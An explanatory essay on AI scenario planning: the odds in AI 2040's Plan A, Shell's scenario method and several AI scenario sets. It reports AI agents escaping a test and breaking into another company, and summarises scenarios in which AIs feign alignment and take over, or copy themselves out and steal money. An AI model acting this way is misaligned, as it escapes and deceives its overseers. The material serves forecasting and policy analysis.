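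80,000 Hours summarised the authors' odds differently, as 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", and reported that Kokotajlo saw a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. The 5–20% range is probably higher because it includes futures that only resemble Plan A. The 15% figure is lower than the 19–30% chance of takeover implied by the supplement, and may refer to a narrower kind of disaster.

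Kokotajlo's own odds also moved within weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. By the time of the Lawfare interview in early August, Kokotajlo had raised the odds of Plan A, the slowdown, from 15% to 18% and cut those of Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%, making the two almost equally likely. The story itself hadn't changed, so readers couldn't learn of the new odds from it.

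### What someone who pictures only Plan A would get wrong

Lifland's estimate of a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A is conditional on governments adopting the plan. For a rough overall forecast, one can weight each plan's outcome by that plan's odds. The following calculation does this only as an illustration, and none of the authors published it.

The midpoints of the five ranges are 9%, 11.5%, 16.5%, 15% and 37.5%. They add up to 89.5%, so dividing each by 0.895 gives weights that add up to 100%.

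| Plan | Midpoint | Weight | Chance of avoiding takeover | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 10.1% | 72% | 7.2% |
| B | 11.5% | 12.8% | 50% | 6.4% |
| C+ | 16.5% | 18.4% | 45% | 8.3% |
| C | 15% | 16.8% | 40% | 6.7% |
| D | 37.5% | 41.9% | 25% | 10.5% |
| **Total** | **89.5%** | **100%** | | **39.1%** |

The weighted chance is about 39%, just over half of 72%. The same method gives about a 20% chance of a great future, compared with 42% under Plan A alone.

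Plan D also contributes more to the total than Plan A does, because it is much more likely, even though it is the most dangerous plan in the table. On these figures, 27% of the futures without a takeover follow Plan D's race, and only 18% follow Plan A's treaty.

The calculation combines one author's view of outcomes with five authors' views of what governments will do. It also treats the midpoint of each range as the group's opinion. For Plan D the midpoint is 37.5%, but the five stated odds average about 33%. Using 33% changes the result only slightly, to 40%. The calculation also leaves out the remaining 10.5% of futures, which includes Plan S. If all of those futures ended in a takeover, the overall chance of avoiding one would be 35%, and if none did, it would be about 46%.

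The estimate for the race affects the total more. Replacing Lifland's 25% for Plan D with Kokotajlo's 10% lowers the total to 33%, and using Greenblatt's 55% raises it to 52%.

A harder problem is that governments able to agree on Plan A might differ from others in ways that help, such as being more competent or having had a clearer warning. Lifland's figures describe what happens if somebody attempts each plan in 2029, and the chance of success could be higher in worlds where Plan A actually happens.

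### Length and probability

AI 2040 covers Plan A in its main text, in chapters running from 2027 to 2040, and puts Plans B, C, D and S in a shared appendix. Plan D, the most likely branch, gets a short sketch that stops in early 2031. Dividing the PDF's 90 pages in proportion to the weights above would give Plan D about 38 pages and Plan A about 9.

The mismatch is smaller for someone who reads both scenarios. The sketch of Plan D relies on AI 2027, which is about 50 pages long, for the rest of the story. The authors had already described a race in detail there and had little reason to do it again. But this only helps readers who follow the reference, and the race they find there takes place three years earlier under a different president.

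AI 2040 also has a good reason for covering an unlikely future in the most detail. The detail was meant to test whether the paper's recommendation would work, which a sketch couldn't have done.

Even the range of 3–15% overstates how likely the long story is, because it covers all futures with a verified international slowdown and open research. The story adds a particular sequence of pauses, payments and treaties, and a good ending. Multiplying the range's midpoint of 9% by Lifland's 42% gives about a 4% chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future. The chance that it does so in the way the story describes is much lower.

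### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project wrote at such length because of an idea it calls "scenario scrutiny", which is that someone with a policy proposal should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. It treats failure to write one as a serious warning about the proposal. Success shows only that the proposal meets a minimum standard.

The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. The goal of beating China to AGI, for example, leaves open what the winner does with its lead. If China is a year behind, the winner could use that year for sabotage, negotiate a bargain or simply enjoy the economic growth. A proposal to retrain workers runs into trouble when AI can also do their new jobs. Making AI companies liable for harm may be useful in general, but it does little to help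 a company that must choose between using an AI it can't trust and losing to a rival two months behind.

Plan A considers what would happen if the deal broke down after several years. By then the world would have far more computing power, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a hundred times as much might make AI research ten times faster. A failed slowdown could therefore lead to a faster race than the one it prevented. So Plan A has the two countries fit new data centres with switches that let either side destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its new centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them and the owner would rather destroy them than let that happen. Readers may find this arrangement absurd, but it is specific enough for them to say exactly what is wrong with it, unlike a promise to "make the agreement robust".

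The test is weaker at the start of the story because, as Kokotajlo admitted, the scenario assumes the government does what the authors recommend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained that America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The scenario therefore tests whether China would follow its incentives but partly exempts the American government from the same test. Yet Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China, a real slowdown by the companies and full research transparency all seemed unlikely. The story tests the consequences of these steps much more thoroughly than the likelihood that anyone would take them.

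Alexander suggested a more modest use for the plan, as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A, even if Plan A is unlikely.

### When a recommended path looks like a likely one

Describing a future in detail can make it seem more probable, even to the people writing it. AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its argument for scenario scrutiny, citing the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. It called anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Plan A is especially prone to this because it is the longest and most detailed branch, and the one readers are supposed to want.

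Calling Plan A a recommendation does not fully separate it from prediction, because the AI Futures Project says on the scenario's front page that the effects of adopting it are predictions. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi lists the objection that the scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours told Kokotajlo that it was hard to tell which parts were ideal and which were concessions to politics. He said he felt a bit bad about this, and that the team had noticed the problem before publication and written a supplement on it but could have been clearer.

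His rule for readers was to treat everything as a prediction except the main recommendations, but some passages are both prediction and recommendation. In the story, the American government starts paying each adult citizen a dividend of $45,000 a year in 2032, funded by fees on computing power and robots, while people in other countries get $1,200 on average. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid and would like the payments to become equal in the long run, but the gap is their guess about what American politics would allow.

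The predictions also assume that the world has adopted Plan A. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and quoting that figure as the authors' forecast for 2032 without the condition misrepresents their view. In the supplement, none of the five gave Plan A's adoption more than a 15% chance.

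## How Shell builds a set of scenarios

AI 2027 and AI 2040 each begin with one story that later forks. Companies and governments more often write a few stories that differ from the start, and many use a method that planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed in the early 1970s. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites an American government report that traced 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed to Shell's process. Shell's planners designed their sets mainly to stop managers from assuming that the future would resemble the present, and much less to show how probability was spread over different futures.

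### From Herman Kahn to Shell

The American strategist Herman Kahn developed scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. He later founded the Hudson Institute, where he ran scenario exercises for large companies. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others were doing similar work in France. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the Americans came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while the French focused on what ought to happen.

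In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in one of Kahn's exercises. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes the two futures that came out of it. In one, free trade and growth continued, while in the other, the "world of internal contradictions", governments turned to protectionism and control. The planners adapted both for Shell, and in their version of the second future the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had. Wack and Newland adopted Kahn's stories but not his probabilities, and required only that a scenario be plausible.

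Before it adopted scenarios, Shell used a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same". Many oil projects also took longer than six years to plan and build. Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971, recommended them to the whole group in 1973, and then phased out the old system.

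### Sets that only listed uncertainties

Wack first tried the method at Shell's French company. He picked two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. Each had two possible outcomes, which gave four scenarios. The scenarios led to simplistic, conflicting strategies and didn't help managers choose between them.

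The first set for Shell as a whole did no better. One scenario continued the company's existing forecast. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax revenue, economic growth fell by half, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack thought this set would meet most definitions of a good one, because it covered a wide range and each story was internally consistent. But top managers could not act on it, and he summed up the usual reaction as "So what! What do I do with scenarios?"

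Planners often conclude at this point that managers can't cope with uncertainty. Wack disagreed, because Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theories, data from similar rock formations and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them a list of possible events but no way to reason about it. Wack called such sets "first-generation" scenarios. He thought planners had to write them to learn what to study next, but that they were no use for making decisions.

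### Separating what is settled from what is open

Wack looked for what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can be sure that the flood will reach the foothills in about two days and Benares several days after that.

His team looked for the equivalent in oil by studying what each producing country would want. Iran's production would soon outrun its new discoveries, so its government would have reason to stop expanding output and push for higher prices. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped oil as fast as Western companies hoped, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Meanwhile, Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. The planners concluded that producers would hold back supply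 and that prices would rise steeply. They were unsure when this would happen, how far prices would rise and how consuming countries would respond.

This analysis narrows a set of scenarios because the planners can drop futures that now look impossible and write about the differences that remain. It also creates a risk, because predetermined elements appear in every scenario, like the trunk of a branching story, and a mistake about one affects the whole set.

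In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios. In three, an oil supply disruption occurred in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. These three differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody solved the problem. The other three assumed there would somehow be enough oil, and the planners wrote them to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect this.

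The best known of these was the "three-miracles" scenario, which managers who had been planning for steady expansion were relying on without realizing it. The world would have to find vast new reserves, producers would have to pump them at whatever rate consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each producing region. If there were five such regions and the outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

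### The procedure, with an example

Planners who use Shell's approach today usually name a decision, separate what is settled from what is uncertain, and pick the uncertainties that matter most. They then write two to four consistent stories, test their plans against each one, and choose signposts, which are observable events that are more likely in one scenario than in another.

Many scenario planners pick two uncertainties and cross them in a two-by-two matrix. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, promoted this format at the Global Business Network, a consultancy he founded with Wack and others. Wilkinson and Kupers say the matrix was never central at Shell, though people often think of it as Shell's own method. Wack's French exercise had the same four-box layout, and he had found it inadequate. The matrix can work better than his did if planners study the subject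 first and don't simply use the two most obvious uncertainties.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an electricity company must decide this year whether to build a large gas power station. Its planners first ask the people who will make the decision what worries them. Shell took this step seriously after its executives ignored many of the scenarios of the 1980s. One head of its scenario team spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each.

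The planners then list what is settled. The company's old coal station must close in 2031, and several data centres that will need power are already under construction. Many other things are uncertain, including the price of gas, growth in demand, the cost of batteries, a possible carbon tax and local opposition. The planners judge that gas prices and demand matter most to this decision, and cross them:

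| | Gas is cheap | Gas is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand grows fast** | *Boom*: new gas fields supply new factories and data centres | *Squeeze*: exports drain the gas supply while demand soars |
| **Demand grows slowly** | *Glut*: computing becomes more efficient and gas is plentiful | *Stagnation*: high energy prices drive factories abroad |

Each box becomes a story, and writing it tests whether the combination makes sense. Fast-growing demand would normally push gas prices up, for example, so anyone writing *Boom* must explain where the extra gas comes from. If they can't, they should drop the story.

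Next the company tests three plans against the four stories. The figures are estimated profits or losses in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Boom | Squeeze | Glut | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas station | +500 | −100 | −50 | −400 |
| Wind farm and batteries | +150 | +350 | −150 | +100 |
| Small gas station with room to expand | +300 | +50 | +50 | −100 |

The large station makes money only in *Boom*. The small one is never the worst choice, so a cautious company might prefer it. Which plan has the highest average profit depends on how likely each story is. If all four are equally likely, it is the wind farm, at about $113 million. If *Boom* has a 70% chance and the others have 10% each, it is the large station, at $295 million. People disagree about whether planners should state such odds.

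Finally, the company chooses signposts, which are events that would make one scenario more likely than another. Suppose data-centre owners have a 60% chance of signing long-term power contracts by next summer if demand is going to grow fast, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing those contracts would triple the odds of fast growth, so a company that had given fast growth a 50% chance should raise that to 75%.

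The matrix also leaves out most of the possible combinations. Five uncertainties with two possibilities each produce 32 combinations, and four stories can show only four of them. Each story has to assume something about batteries, the carbon tax and local opposition, even though none of these appears on an axis. If all four stories assume that batteries stay expensive, but batteries become very cheap instead, the company could build the wrong plant after testing it against every scenario.

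### Why the middle story causes trouble

Wack later called six scenarios "far too many". According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell commonly used three by the mid-1970s, but having three tempted managers to treat the middle one as a best guess. Two became the norm from 1989. The claim about the middle scenario comes from practitioners' experience, without figures for how often managers chose it.

Shell's 1977 set had three scenarios. In one, President Carter restored confidence and trade grew. In another, inflation and conflict damaged the world economy. The third, *Convalescence*, described a slow recovery. A manager who had to put one number in a budget could easily treat *Convalescence* as the official forecast and the other two as the margins of error.

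The middle scenario is not necessarily the most likely. Suppose oil will cost $100 a barrel if a group of producers keeps its agreement and $30 if the agreement collapses. A scenario with oil at $65 may then describe a price that almost nobody expects, even though it looks moderate.

The problem seems to come more from putting the stories on a single scale than from having three of them. Shell went back to three scenarios in 2005, and these had no obvious middle. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani explain in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) that societies want efficiency, social cohesion and security but cannot fully have all three. Each scenario favoured two of these goals over the third.

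A set of two scenarios has no middle one, but it can easily become a good future and a bad one. Wilkinson and Kupers write that such a pair teaches little, because "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". Andersson found that Shell's own scenarios from 1967 onwards repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world led by markets with a declining world dominated by governments. A reader of those sets would hardly ever see a future in which heavy regulation worked well.

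### Changing what managers take for granted

In 1972, Shell's managers sat through unusually long presentations and seemed to appreciate them. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

He concluded that his team had been wrong to aim for scenarios that would not embarrass them when later compared with events. Managers make decisions using their own mental picture of how the world works, and a good document makes no difference if that picture stays the same. From then on he judged scenarios by whether they changed that picture. Newland described the job as "trying to manipulate people into being open-minded".

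The 1973 scenarios were therefore more forceful. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and the set became known as "the Rapids". The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their oil concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry would become a low-growth one. They replaced the 1972 stories in which supply was sufficient with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

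These scenarios differed in timing and in how governments would respond, but all of them included a disruption. Wack wanted managers to leave with one belief, that a disruption was coming. In this respect, his most famous set was closer to a forecast than to the open-ended exploration people now associate with Shell. In 1972 his team already considered a supply disruption the most likely outcome, though it published no probabilities.

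### Did scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices rose steeply. According to Wack, Shell's managers already understood why producers would restrict supply, and the company adjusted faster because its national branches shared a picture of what was happening and could each respond in their own way.

The planners deserve credit for warning top management of a supply disruption a year earlier. They had sound reasons for expecting one, though they expected it in 1975. The date of the Rapids scenarios is less clear. Wack dates them to 1973, but Cornelius and colleagues place them in 1974, after the embargo had begun.

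Others also foresaw problems with fuel supply. Andersson notes that a 1967 study at BP, one of Shell's main rivals, predicted that the producers' organisation OPEC would restrict supply. By 1972 President Nixon had publicly acknowledged a coming fuel shortage. Andersson calls the later story of Shell's foresight a "mythologization" that began with Wack's own articles and continued with Schwartz, who was by then selling scenario training to other companies. She also argues that Shell used its scenarios to influence governments, which gave it another reason to present them as far-sighted.

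Wilkinson and Kupers admire the method and interviewed almost all the surviving veterans of Shell's team, but they had "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They said this was true of the 1970s oil crises too.

It is also unclear whether the scenarios changed what Shell did before the embargo. Wack wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that scenarios became established at Shell only after senior leaders took more responsibility for them and the company trained its staff and redesigned its planning system. Shell was also less centralised than its rivals before the scenario work began, which could partly explain how quickly it adjusted.

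Even if the scenarios did help, one success is weak evidence for the method. Suppose 20 large companies each write scenarios, and each has an independent 10% chance of describing the next great shock by luck. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them will get it right, and that is the company people will write about. Shell has also tried many times, producing 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates by 2013. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, credit its scenarios with anticipating the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but admit that they underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. To tell skill from luck, someone would have to count the hits and misses across all the rounds and compare them with what other companies expected at the time.

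### Evidence from other organisations

Companies have used scenarios for half a century, yet the World Economic Forum (2023) wrote that "surprisingly little" research had examined the benefits of corporate foresight. By 2021 researchers had published only about twenty studies testing how scenario planning affects the people who use it. In most of these, they sampled professionals, commonly giving them a questionnaire before and after a workshop. Participants often reported thinking more broadly or talking to colleagues more openly. It is hard to tell from such studies whether the workshop caused these changes or something else did in the meantime, such as layoffs or a change of leadership. People who have just spent two days on an exercise may also be inclined to say it was worthwhile.

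Few studies have looked at company performance. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared firms that used scenarios with firms that didn't. The firms that used them showed some signs of better performance but tended to do worse on customer service. The study relied partly on managers' ratings of their own firms. A comparison like this also can't show whether scenarios improved performance, since a well-managed or profitable company may be more willing to pay for them. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a later survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal foresight work helped firms notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. These are benefits to how a company works, and they don't establish that it made better decisions or more money.

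Almost all published case studies describe successes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because readers can't learn from them when the method fails. Hodgkinson and Wright published one of the few detailed accounts of a failure in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*. A later paper, *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compares that case with a successful one and suggests that interviewing managers beforehand can help show whether they are ready to listen. Managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or pass responsibility to others are poor candidates. This advice is useful, but it implies that scenarios work least well in the companies that most need to change, and it rests on two cases.

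*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. A planning team wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote alternatives that kept their old assumptions. Over the following years, the centre adopted one of the rejected ideas, partnering with private companies. The scenarios may have made the centre more open to this, but commercial spaceflight was growing anyway, and the study's lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than thirty years.

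Companies can also write scenarios without using them much. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of reports by 24 large Australian companies on how climate change might affect them. Most of the companies gave few details of how they had built their scenarios or used them to inform strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

The best evidence on decisions concerns judgements about particular investments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier evidence about executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent". The researchers asked professionals to judge long-term investments before and after considering a scenario. People became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario and less favourable if it was wasteful,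 though those who had been very confident beforehand were hard to sway. The study tested only a single use of scenarios, and a changed judgement is not necessarily a better one. Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether judgements improve. For example, Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024) used games in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

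If a single scenario can move a judgement in either direction, whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision. The delivery company UPS considered four scenarios when setting its strategy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers decided to invest in retail shops because of one of them, about a deregulated global market. That may have been a good investment, but unless the managers also checked how the shops would do in the other three scenarios, they had planned for only one of the four.

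## Sets of parallel stories about AI

Many sets of AI scenarios arrange their stories along axes, and the simplest use two axes to define four stories. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines how far AI advances by 2030 with how well prepared workers are for it. In one story, *Supercharged Progress*, AI improves exponentially and most people have the skills to benefit.

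The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI* in July 2025. Its five stories vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and in whether a single dominant developer builds the most advanced AI or several compete. Each story forks into two endings, as AI 2027 does.

The two axes are mainly a guide for readers. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the same stories, calls the axes "not precisely defined" and says each story's position is approximate. The team started from a much longer list of uncertainties to find its stories.

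### From 25 factors to nine questions

In August 2024 the Centre for Future Generations began work on a list of 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It kept nine from the middle of the chain of cause and effect. Public backlash was left out of the nine because it matters mainly by making a treaty or a halt more likely, and job losses were left out because they depend largely on what AI can do.

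The team turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question:

| Factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse that kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or shifts elections by over 3% |
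| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
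| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

### Which combinations the team left out

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team used morphological analysis, which lists every combination and then removes those that make no sense or add little. To save time, it judged pairs and triplets of answers instead of all 512 futures one by one, since ruling out a single pair removes a quarter of the futures.

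The Centre for Future Generations describes four exclusions from its scenarios. It set alignment aside in futures where AI can't automate AI research, because it thought such AI would be less capable and less dangerous. It also ruled out an arms race in those futures, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority without rapid gains.

The third rule excluded futures that combined a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless a treaty coordinated development. Part of this is simple logic, since an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But the rule also excludes futures in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, because the team's definitions count those as a narrow American lead too. None of the ten endings has China clearly in front.

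The team also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible, but thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the set small. Readers might take the repeated link between powerful open models and disaster in these stories as a finding, but the team decided on it in advance.

Applying these four rules to all 512 combinations leaves 210, though the team did not publish this count. The team reduced these to about ten by grouping similar futures and asking which differences would change a policymaker's decision. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on judgement about what was relevant, and a team with other priorities could have followed the same procedure and published different stories.

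### What the experts changed

Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team invited nobody directly affiliated with the AI industry, to keep commercial interests out. It sent the experts a first draft in September 2024 and held structured feedback sessions in November, borrowing from the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds.

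The experts changed at least one story substantially. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the team made that the story's second ending. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, the team also rewrote an ending of its *Take-off* story to spread advanced AI across more developers. Late changes like this one didn't go through another structured round of outside review.

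### Five stories and ten endings

Progress is gradual in the first two stories and faster in the other three.

| Story | Main assumptions | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plateau* | Good training data runs out, agents stay unreliable and investors lose interest | *A bright winter*: a last huge training run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool | *Decentralised mayhem*: the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers exploit it |
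| *Big AI* | Agents are useful but need supervision, and a few American companies dominate | *The agent economy*: Europe builds competitive open models | *Silicon blackmail*: American companies suspend services in Europe, which has no good alternative |
| *Diplomacy* | AI speeds up its own development, alignment lags, and an incident brings governments together | *Licensed utopia*: researchers learn to detect deception, and a treaty licenses advanced AI | *Unstable pause*: AI's reasoning becomes unreadable, and the US and China loosen their agreement |
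| *Arms race* | Both governments treat AI as a military asset and can't verify what the other is doing | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff ends in a truce |
| *Take-off* | AI takes over AI research, and companies put speed before safety | *The cognitive revolution*: AI mostly serves people, who live in abundance | *Loss of control*: most AIs were only pretending to be aligned, and they take over |

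AI 2027 splits at a vote, but only some of these stories split at a decision. *Arms race* splits on whether China invades or blockades Taiwan, and *Big AI* splits largely on how far an American restriction on open models reaches abroad. *Plateau* splits on whether a training run works, which nobody in the story can choose.

*Take-off* tells a single story up to early 2030, by which time AI runs entire organisations, and then splits into two endings. They differ in whether the AIs are broadly aligned, which is already settled by then, although people find out later. A policymaker looking for a moment to act has to go back to late 2027, when the leading company's executives dismiss researchers who suspect that its AI is telling them what they want to hear.

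The endings also stop at different times. *Hot war* ends in mid-2028 with the US threatening a nuclear response, while *Licensed utopia* continues to late 2032. The four extra years may explain some of the difference between them.

### Other sets for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) contains five stories that British officials wrote quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The officials chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. According to the office, removing implausible combinations left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The officials deliberately included no largely favourable future, because they assumed no UK government action and most of their experts thought a good outcome would require it. The 2026 set keeps that assumption but adds a more hopeful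 story, *Augmented Growth*, to balance risks with opportunities.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) varied only the rate of AI progress. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates in their four stories. They scored AI in each story on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and added two variants per story in which some abilities develop differently. They thought the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four.

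The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, chose its two AI Pathways from futures that people often mention but rarely describe in detail, rather than deriving them from axes. In the *Tool AI* pathway, powerful systems with little autonomy give society many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the *d/acc* pathway (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups drive progress from the bottom up, with an emphasis on defensive technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both pathways after interviewing experts.

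| Set | Axes | Stories | Horizon | Superintelligence? | Plateau? | Odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress; concentration of developers | 5, with 2 endings each | 2028 to 2032, plus an epilogue to 2196 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | 5 | 2030 | Not explicitly | Slow progress | No |
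| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | 5 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Nearly: AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No: progress slows after 2028 in two stories | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Rate of progress | 4, with 8 variants | 2030 | Yes, in one variant | Yes | No |
| Foresight Institute | None | 2 | No end year announced | No: *Tool AI* does without AGI | No | No, but forecasting questions accompany them |

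In the Foresight Institute's *Tool AI*, people deliberately limit AI's autonomy while making it more powerful. In the slow stories elsewhere in the table, AI instead stays limited because of obstacles such as a shortage of data or computing power.

### What AI progress overtook in 2026

The OECD's *Progress Stalls* scenario went out of date almost at once. It describes AI in mid-2030 that can complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, with a success rate of at least 50%. According to the Government Office for Science, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put the figure at around 12 hours in February 2026, the same month the OECD paper came out.

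In one scenario, Hobbs and colleagues took the task lengths AI could manage in 2025 and assumed they would double once more before progress stopped. They also reported that the length for software tasks had been doubling every seven months. If a trend like that continues, AI will pass that scenario's limit in about seven months.

AI could still stall before 2030, but it would now do so at a higher level than the OECD paper describes. Early evidence also suggests that AI can complete some coding tasks that take people weeks. That approaches the paper's *Progress Continues* scenario, in which AI can do many month-long professional tasks by 2030, although the scenario covers much more than coding.

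The opening of *Plateau* hasn't held up either. By late 2026 in that story, progress has flattened, investment has dried up and general-purpose agents still get lost in long tasks. METR's figure alone contradicts much of this. In *Big AI*, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, but the Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that China led in open models and had ended America's uncontested leadership.

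The timeline in *Diplomacy* was too slow in one respect. In the story, an AI called Nova copies itself to outside servers in late 2027 and takes about $140,000 through scams and cryptocurrency theft. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year earlier.

The British officials revised their slow story from 2023, *AI Disappoints*, and renamed it *Slow Burn* because they had come to think AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In the new version, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Both versions score 1 out of 5 for capability, so the scores alone don't show how much the officials' idea of slow progress changed.

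### A set that rival authors wrote

Separate authors have also produced a set of AI stories without coordinating. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, tried to enlarge this set by offering $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It named *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as earlier stories that were good enough. It also offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast.

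Lifland was disappointed with the alternatives the team received, and in July 2026 his colleague Larsen asked again. In *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a blog post published the day after AI 2040, he called for a large set of competing scenarios, some of them predictions and others recommendations. He complained that rival plans were abstract enough to fit many futures, which made contradictions hard to find. He suggested writing scenarios about an indefinite halt to AI progress, a slowdown that starts with domestic regulation, an arms-control treaty for AI chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI.

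Larsen also wanted versions of Plan A that each made one important change. For example, one version could limit computing power, in response to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who had criticised the plan for letting so much of it build up. Comparing that version with the original would show the effect of the limit.

A library of parallel stories would be useful for testing plans, but a reader couldn't estimate probabilities by counting its stories. Some stories recommend an outcome rather than predict it, so ten that recommend a treaty wouldn't mean a treaty was more likely. Counting only the predictions would also be unreliable, because many of their writers share assumptions and read one another's drafts.

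### Why ten stories can be worth fewer than two

The authors are closely linked. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's authors, reviewed AI 2027. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's set. The Centre took early ideas from *What 2026 looks like* and generally used AI 2027's forecast of computing power as an upper limit. Its authors also met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's work.

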